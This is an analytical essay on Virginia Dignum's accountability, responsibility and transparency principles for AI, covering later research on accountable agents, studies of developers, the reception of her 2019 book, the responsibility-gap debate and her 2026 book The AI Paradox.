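Later work on software agents treats explanation as only part of accountability. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) surveys how law, healthcare, public administration and other fields use the term "accountability", and finds little agreement. One review it cites counted 113 conceptions in 217 articles about non-governmental organisations alone. The survey includes ART, and the paper's own model keeps a duty to explain and justify one's actions to others, like the one in Dignum's September definition.

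The rest of the model comes mostly from research on human institutions. Accountability is a relationship in which one party may demand an account from another. It has three phases: the party asked for the account gives information, the two debate it, and the party that demanded it passes judgement. The judgement may lead to punishment, compensation, repair of the original failure or a change that prevents a repeat.

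Cranefield and Oren illustrate this with a hypothetical earthquake. A supply robot arrives hours late, and injured people get worse. The human operator asks why the robot did not take the direct route, and learns that a rescue robot was blocking it. The detour led to an obstacle that was not on the map. The operator asks why the robot did not request a new aerial survey, and it cites a norm that allows this only when its map is at least a day old. Its map was two hours old. The operator lowers the limit to one hour and sends a large drone with the supplies.

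The operator also postpones the mapping drones' maintenance so that they can fly more often. Several stop working a few days later, and the operator's supervisor holds the operator to account. The example is good because the human's explanation gets the same scrutiny as the robot's. Changing a norm also works on a robot that has nothing to lose, unlike the sanctions in Dignum's early models.

Cranefield and Oren complain that research on agents often leaves accountability undefined, and treats software as something for others to hold to account instead of as a participant that can give and demand accounts. They do not criticise ART directly, but their three phases make it easier to see what is missing from it. Dignum's September definition covers the information phase and perhaps some of the debate phase. It does not establish who may demand an explanation, who judges whether it is good enough,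 or what happens if it isn't.

Their proposal is a research agenda, and they have not built such a system. One of the unsolved problems is what an agent should record, since it can't later explain what it failed to store, and a complete record would overwhelm most people. They also leave aside who caused a failure, which they say other researchers have studied thoroughly. A judge in their scheme would still need a separate rule for dividing blame among the companies behind the car.

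### What developers did with the principles

In *Ethically Aligned Design*, Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson (2019) at the University of Jyväskylä in Finland made earlier and more practical use of ART, applying its three concepts in a study of software developers. They tested RESOLVEDD, a nine-step procedure from business ethics that helps people without philosophical training work through a moral problem and justify their decision. The participants were five teams of four or five undergraduates on an information systems course. Each team had to design and prototype a futuristic product and use the procedure in doing so.

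Vakkuri and colleagues added commitment to ART because they wanted to know why a developer would consider ethics at all. The students mostly would not have done so unless required to. All five teams were critical of the exercise and cared more about whether their product was useful and viable. The researchers conclude that requiring ethical work gets immediate results, but that these disappear once the pressure stops.

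The procedure documented each decision and the reasons for it, which made the design process more transparent, but not the product. Vakkuri and colleagues consider ART's version of transparency too narrow because it concentrates on algorithms and data and leaves out the decisions developers make during development. This is a fair criticism of the 2017 wording, although in her work on values Dignum had long asked designers to make such decisions explicit.

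The study found that RESOLVEDD "does not deliver accountability". Some teams said they were not accountable because they had made only a concept or prototype. Others assigned accountability to the end user or could not explain how anyone would handle it.

The other two findings are more encouraging. The students reflected more on their own responsibility, and the presence of an ethical tool seemed to increase it even though they had not chosen to use it. However, every team used RESOLVEDD, so the researchers can't separate its effect from that of a teacher telling students to think about ethics. Responsibility here also means an inner sense of duty, which the researchers illustrate by asking whether one would be happy to use one's own system, whereas Dignum's chain is about traceable links to people. A team could feel more responsible while breaking the chain by handing the problem to its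 users, and some of these teams may have done so.

*Implementing Ethics in AI* (2019), a set of industrial case studies, starts from ART but calls responsibility its "least accurately defined part" and replaces it with a broader account. The criticism seems right, given how often Dignum changed her own wording.

### Whether principles can guide action

A developer could accept all three principles and still not know what to build, because ART does not specify how detailed an explanation must be, how far back the chain of responsibility should go or who may see the code. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), another study of industry, found that academic debate about values such as transparency did not seem to have affected practice. Developers thought of harm mainly as physical injury, ignored wider social effects, and left the main responsibility to users, regardless of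 how responsible the developers themselves felt. Dignum later acknowledged part of the problem in *Relational Artificial Intelligence* (2022), observing that organisations agree on the need for ethical principles but their recommendations differ considerably in how they interpret and apply them.

She had already answered this kind of objection in her 2017 and 2018 texts. She wrote that responsible AI is more than ticking ethical boxes or adding features to a finished system. Researchers and developers need training to recognise their own responsibility. Governments and citizens need to regulate liability. People also need to participate in shaping the technology, because they live and work with it differently across cultures. In September 2017 she gave machines that reason about ethics equal weight with these social measures, but her March 2018 essay no longer lists such machines as a separate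 requirement.

The reply is sensible, but it changes the role of the principles. The essay ends by saying that "only then" are accountability, responsibility and transparency possible, which makes them results that training, law and public involvement should produce. A developer who wants instructions has to look to those measures. The Finnish study suggests that training alone will not be enough, since the students did the ethical work mainly because they had to. Regulation is therefore the most important part of her reply, but there she offers lawmakers questions rather than proposed rules.

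## The 2019 book and its reception

Dignum's short textbook *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* brought together her work on values, machine ethics and the ART principles. (Her 2017 paper on the European labour market has the same main title.) Springer published the book in November 2019, about a year after she moved to Umeå, and the title page gives only her Swedish address, but much of the content comes from Delft. In the preface, dated May 2019, Dignum thanks Jeroen van den Hoven and the Delft computer scientist Catholijn Jonker. She also thanks Michael Winikoff, a co-author of the paper on the meal-choosing robot, for his critical reading of the manuscript.

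### The argument across seven chapters

The first chapter compares an algorithm to a recipe for apple pie, since the pie also depends on the apples and the cook. An AI system's results likewise depend on which data people chose, who built the system and how they tested it, so blaming "the algorithm" overlooks most of the decisions. Chapter 2 describes AI in terms of autonomy, adaptability and interaction, which Dignum had meant ART to complement. Chapter 3 introduces the main ethical theories and outlines the steps a machine would need to apply them.

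Most of the Delft material is in the next two chapters. Chapter 4 covers ART and Design for Values, along with Responsible Research and Innovation, an approach that gives society a say in the direction of research. Chapter 5 discusses whether AI systems can be ethical and how one would design an artificial moral agent. Chapter 6 deals with governance, codes of conduct, diversity and how people talk about AI. The last chapter covers jobs, education and the risks to safety, democracy and human dignity.

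The book spends about three pages near the end on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. Dignum says at the outset that the book is about the present, and that the aim of AI is to support human well-being, not to create superhuman machines. This is a reasonable choice for a book of about 120 pages, but it leaves a gap in the argument, because the people accountable for a system may be unable to stop it if it is much more capable than they are.

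### Ethics in, by and for design

Chapters 4 to 6 roughly follow a division Dignum made in 2018. Ethics in design concerns whether developers consider a system's ethical and social effects while building it. Ethics by design means giving the system itself some ability to reason about ethics. Ethics for design concerns whether the people and institutions involved act with integrity, which codes, standards and certification are supposed to ensure.

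Suppose a prison service wants software to advise on parole, one of the book's examples of an important decision. Under ethics in design, the developers would ask which prisoners the records describe badly before writing any code. Under ethics by design, the software would weigh a prisoner's liberty against public safety. Ethics for design might require an outside body to certify the software before use.

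Separating the task of building AI carefully from the task of building AI that can reason about ethics is useful because a team can do either without the other. In a passage that Yorke-Smith (2020) quotes in a review of the book, Dignum writes that AI decisions have real ethical consequences whether or not the system can reason about ethics.

The borders between Dignum's categories are not fixed. In 2018 Dignum counted regulation as part of ethics in design, but lecture slides from 2019 list it under ethics for designers. The same slides put ART under ethics in design, which makes it a set of demands on developers more than on machines.

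### Why responsibility never lies with the machine

In the book's first chapter, Dignum argues from three premises:

1. AI systems are artefacts, tools that people build for a purpose.
2. An artefact cannot be a responsible actor.
3. AI systems act on behalf of people and companies, which in many countries already have legal personhood (they can own property, sign contracts and face a court).

The first two premises imply that responsibility never lies with an AI system. Dignum uses the third to argue that the law does not need to make AI systems legal persons. She associates the idea of legal personhood for AI with the European Parliament and considers it closer to science fiction than to science.

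Dignum's argument depends mostly on the claim that artefacts cannot be responsible, since hardly anyone would deny that people build AI systems. Being made for a purpose can't be the whole reason, because people also create companies for a purpose, and Dignum relies on the law's ability to hold companies responsible. She could reply that a company, unlike a program, contains people who understand criticism and has money to pay damages. That seems right, but then AI systems cannot be responsible because they lack these things, not because somebody made them, and "never" becomes a prediction about what machines will lack in future. An essay from the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute makes the more careful claim that people are responsible "by default" for anything artificial, which leaves room for exceptions.

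The most serious objection concerns systems that keep learning. 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, summarises what the philosopher Andreas Matthias in 2004 called the "responsibility gap". People can be responsible for something only if they know about it and can control it. A system that learns from its surroundings may do things its makers could neither predict nor control. Society must then either give up such systems or accept that sometimes no person is responsible for what they do.

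The parole software, for instance, might keep learning after deployment and begin to mark down prisoners who get few visits, without its developers foreseeing this or the prison service noticing. According to the objection, if machines can't be responsible either, nobody is.

Dignum replies that even when designers and users cannot anticipate a system's behaviour, a chain of responsibility must connect it to people. The chain includes much the same people as in her self-driving car example, plus whoever provided the data and the user who accepted the result. So far she has argued only that somebody ought to be answerable, whereas Matthias argues that perhaps nobody can be.

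The reply works better if it looks at the earlier decision to release software that would go on learning unchecked. Although nobody chose to penalise prisoners without visitors, the person who released the software had control and could expect surprises. Dignum comes close to this argument in an interview with The Good Robot, *Virginia Dignum on Engineers, Values and Giving the Public A Voice* (2022), where she holds people accountable for deciding to use a system. She complains that they hide behind "sorry, the system says so". If experts can't understand why a system suggests a particular credit score, court decision or diagnosis, she wants people to reconsider using it. This accepts part of Matthias's dilemma, since it means giving up some learning systems to keep people responsible.

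Even then, the chain may contain many people. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, also assumes that only humans can be responsible, but treats this as the start of the difficulty. Philosophers speak of "many hands" when so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to say who is responsible for it. Coeckelbergh adds "many things", because many pieces of technology contribute as well. Dignum agrees that distributing responsibility correctly is not simple.

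In their survey, Cranefield and Oren also distinguish two meanings of responsibility. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to get something done, while backward-looking responsibility concerns who caused a failure and perhaps who should pay. They read Dignum's principle as being about developers and organisations taking responsibility, which is mostly forward-looking. The preface supports this reading, since it predicts disasters and says that learning from them matters more than assigning blame. Matthias's gap is mainly backward-looking, so it does not excuse anyone from testing the parole software properly. But a prisoner who was kept in prison because of an unforeseen pattern will probably also want someone to be held responsible.

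### What changed after 2017

In *Responsible Autonomy*, Dignum had held owners or users responsible for their AI systems, but had also called a machine the "directly responsible entity" behind a decision. She was also working on a formal account of ART to explore legal personhood for autonomous systems, an idea she dismissed two years later.

In 2018, Dignum wrote that AI systems are artefacts whatever their autonomy or ability to learn, and that responsible AI is about human responsibility. But in her March essay that year, she had not yet ruled out that a machine could be responsible.

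The book separates moral reasoning from responsibility. A machine might still deliberate about ethics, but this no longer makes it responsible, and the people behind it are responsible for the result. Dignum also denies that any artefact is autonomous in the original philosophical sense or can have the moral standing of a human being.

This is a clear improvement, and Dignum gives up little by making it. The 2017 claim about the "directly responsible entity" was about causes, and in that sense a storm can be responsible for a power cut. But some of the old ambiguity remains. In the preface, Dignum writes that the socio-technical system, meaning the technology together with the people and institutions around it, must bear responsibility, and in the next paragraph she writes that people are responsible. Those are different answers, because a prison service could blame "the system" in the wider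 sense as easily as it could blame the software.

### Regulation, certification and codes of conduct

Dignum writes in the book that lists of principles are not enough, and names regulation, certification and codes of conduct as possible ways to act on them. Regulation sets legal duties, certification has someone check a system or organisation against a standard, and a code of conduct states what a profession or company expects of its members. She wants governance to monitor the whole chain of responsibility, which includes governments and educators as well as the companies that build and use AI.

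She argues for these measures partly on commercial grounds. In 2018 slides from Umeå University, she calls ethics "the new green", presents certification as a way to ensure public acceptance, and lists better solutions and a return on investment among the benefits of regulation. This may well persuade companies, but her MOOD project began from the difference between what people accept and what is morally acceptable. A certificate could reassure the public about parole software that treats some prisoners unfairly if the certifier doesn't test for fairness.

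In her 2019 slides, Dignum cites a count of 84 sets of AI principles and warns that endorsing principles does not yet mean complying with them. She also asks whether people should prefer a system that is 95% accurate but gives no explanation or one that is 80% accurate and explains its results. In 2017 she had told researchers to put transparency before performance, but here she lists the choice as a challenge.

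According to the publisher's biography, Dignum was also a member of the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which issued ethics guidelines in 2019. The guidelines have seven requirements: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness (with diversity and non-discrimination), societal and environmental well-being, and accountability. Transparency and accountability are also ART principles, but responsibility, the third ART principle, is not a separate requirement. Dignum's slides show that the OECD and the engineering association IEEE also asked for transparency and accountability, so the overlap is not evidence that ART influenced the group.

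The European list also covers matters that ART does not name, such as safety and fairness. *Responsible AI* (2024), a statistical study of research publications, made similar additions. It adopted Dignum's definition of responsible AI and combined it with Microsoft's standards and another academic account to produce thirteen principles.

### What reviewers made of the book

Yorke-Smith reviewed the book for the journal *Prometheus* in September 2020. He calls it a valuable contribution and recommends it to anyone who wants to know how to build responsible AI from values "in the European fashion". His praise comes from inside Delft, and he remarks that the book fits the university's AI agenda.

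He criticises the book for not detailing how people should act in practice. He thinks a book about principles can hardly be expected to do this, but that case studies would have helped. He also wonders who will read it, since it discusses researchers, developers and users of AI in a rather academic tone. In another review, *Virginia Dignum*, Gold (2021) recommends the book to everyone.

Yorke-Smith also asks who would disagree with the book's central point, that people should design and use AI systems responsibly. He doesn't pursue the question, but it may be the most damaging remark in the review. If everyone agrees with a principle, two teams with incompatible designs for the parole software can both claim to follow it.

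*Reasoning About Responsibility in Autonomous Systems* similarly criticizes discussions that stay abstract and give no clear instructions, though it credits Dignum's book, among other works, with showing why autonomous systems must be trustworthy. It proposes formal methods for reasoning about responsibility, an approach close to Dignum's early work. A worked example like her early model of a conference would have made a good case study.

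### *The AI Paradox*

Princeton University Press published Dignum's next book on AI, *The AI Paradox*, on 17 February 2026. It is for general readers, and each chapter starts from a paradox, such as the claim that solving problems with technology often creates more of them. Dignum's position on responsibility has not changed since 2019. In a blog post about the book, *The AI Paradox* (2026), Dignum writes that AI systems cannot be responsible for consequences, whereas humans can and must be.

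Dignum now pays much more attention to power than she did in 2019. The publisher's page for one chapter, *The Intelligence Paradox*, also lists a 32-page chapter on power and a 30-page chapter on regulation. The 2019 preface said that "we are all responsible", which is true but leaves each person with little of the responsibility. In 2026 she stresses that a small number of actors have disproportionate influence over AI. In an interview with the Carnegie Council, she rejects the idea that AI simply happens to people like the weather, and says people's options start with not building it.

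Dignum devotes a 22-page chapter to superintelligence but doesn't consider it the most urgent threat. She is more worried that people will give up their responsibility by treating AI as an independent decision-maker. She also told the Carnegie Council that if superhuman intelligence means being more intelligent than any one person, people who cooperate already have it. That argument leaves open whether a machine could outperform the cooperating people.

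Kirkus Reviews' *The AI Paradox* reports that Dignum also answers warnings of catastrophe by arguing that AI systems lack humanlike motives and drives. This is not very reassuring, because a machine without such motives can still do harm by pursuing the wrong goal. Dignum's 2019 preface quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want.

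In *What Is Artificial Intelligence Anyway?*, a review for the American magazine *The Nation*, Tarnoff (2026) finds the book's structure effective but disputes its picture of AI as a tool like a car or an aeroplane. Engineers can open up a car and see how it works, but the makers of a large language model can't say precisely why it gave a particular answer. He therefore rejects Dignum's inference that we control AI because we build it.

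This objection is good, and it also applies to the 2019 argument. It weakens her claim about control more than her claim about responsibility. Someone who keeps a tiger is responsible for it partly because tigers are hard to control. Companies do control whether they release a model, even if they don't control everything it does afterwards.

Tarnoff also doubts her account of what AI lacks. He reports that she lists complex reasoning among the things AI struggles with and concludes that no advance will ever fully replace uniquely human traits. Her 2019 slides were more prudent, listing what AI systems could not do "(yet)". She doesn't need the stronger claim to hold companies responsible, since a company should answer for its decision to release a system however well that system reasons.

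Dignum and Tarnoff are closer on policy than their premises suggest. Dignum wants the equivalent of brakes and seat belts for AI, and argues that regulation lets innovation go faster, as brakes do for cars. Tarnoff would rather confine AI to certain areas of life. But in 2022 Dignum was already questioning whether courts, credit scoring and medicine should use systems that experts don't understand. Excluding those systems would keep much of AI out of these areas.
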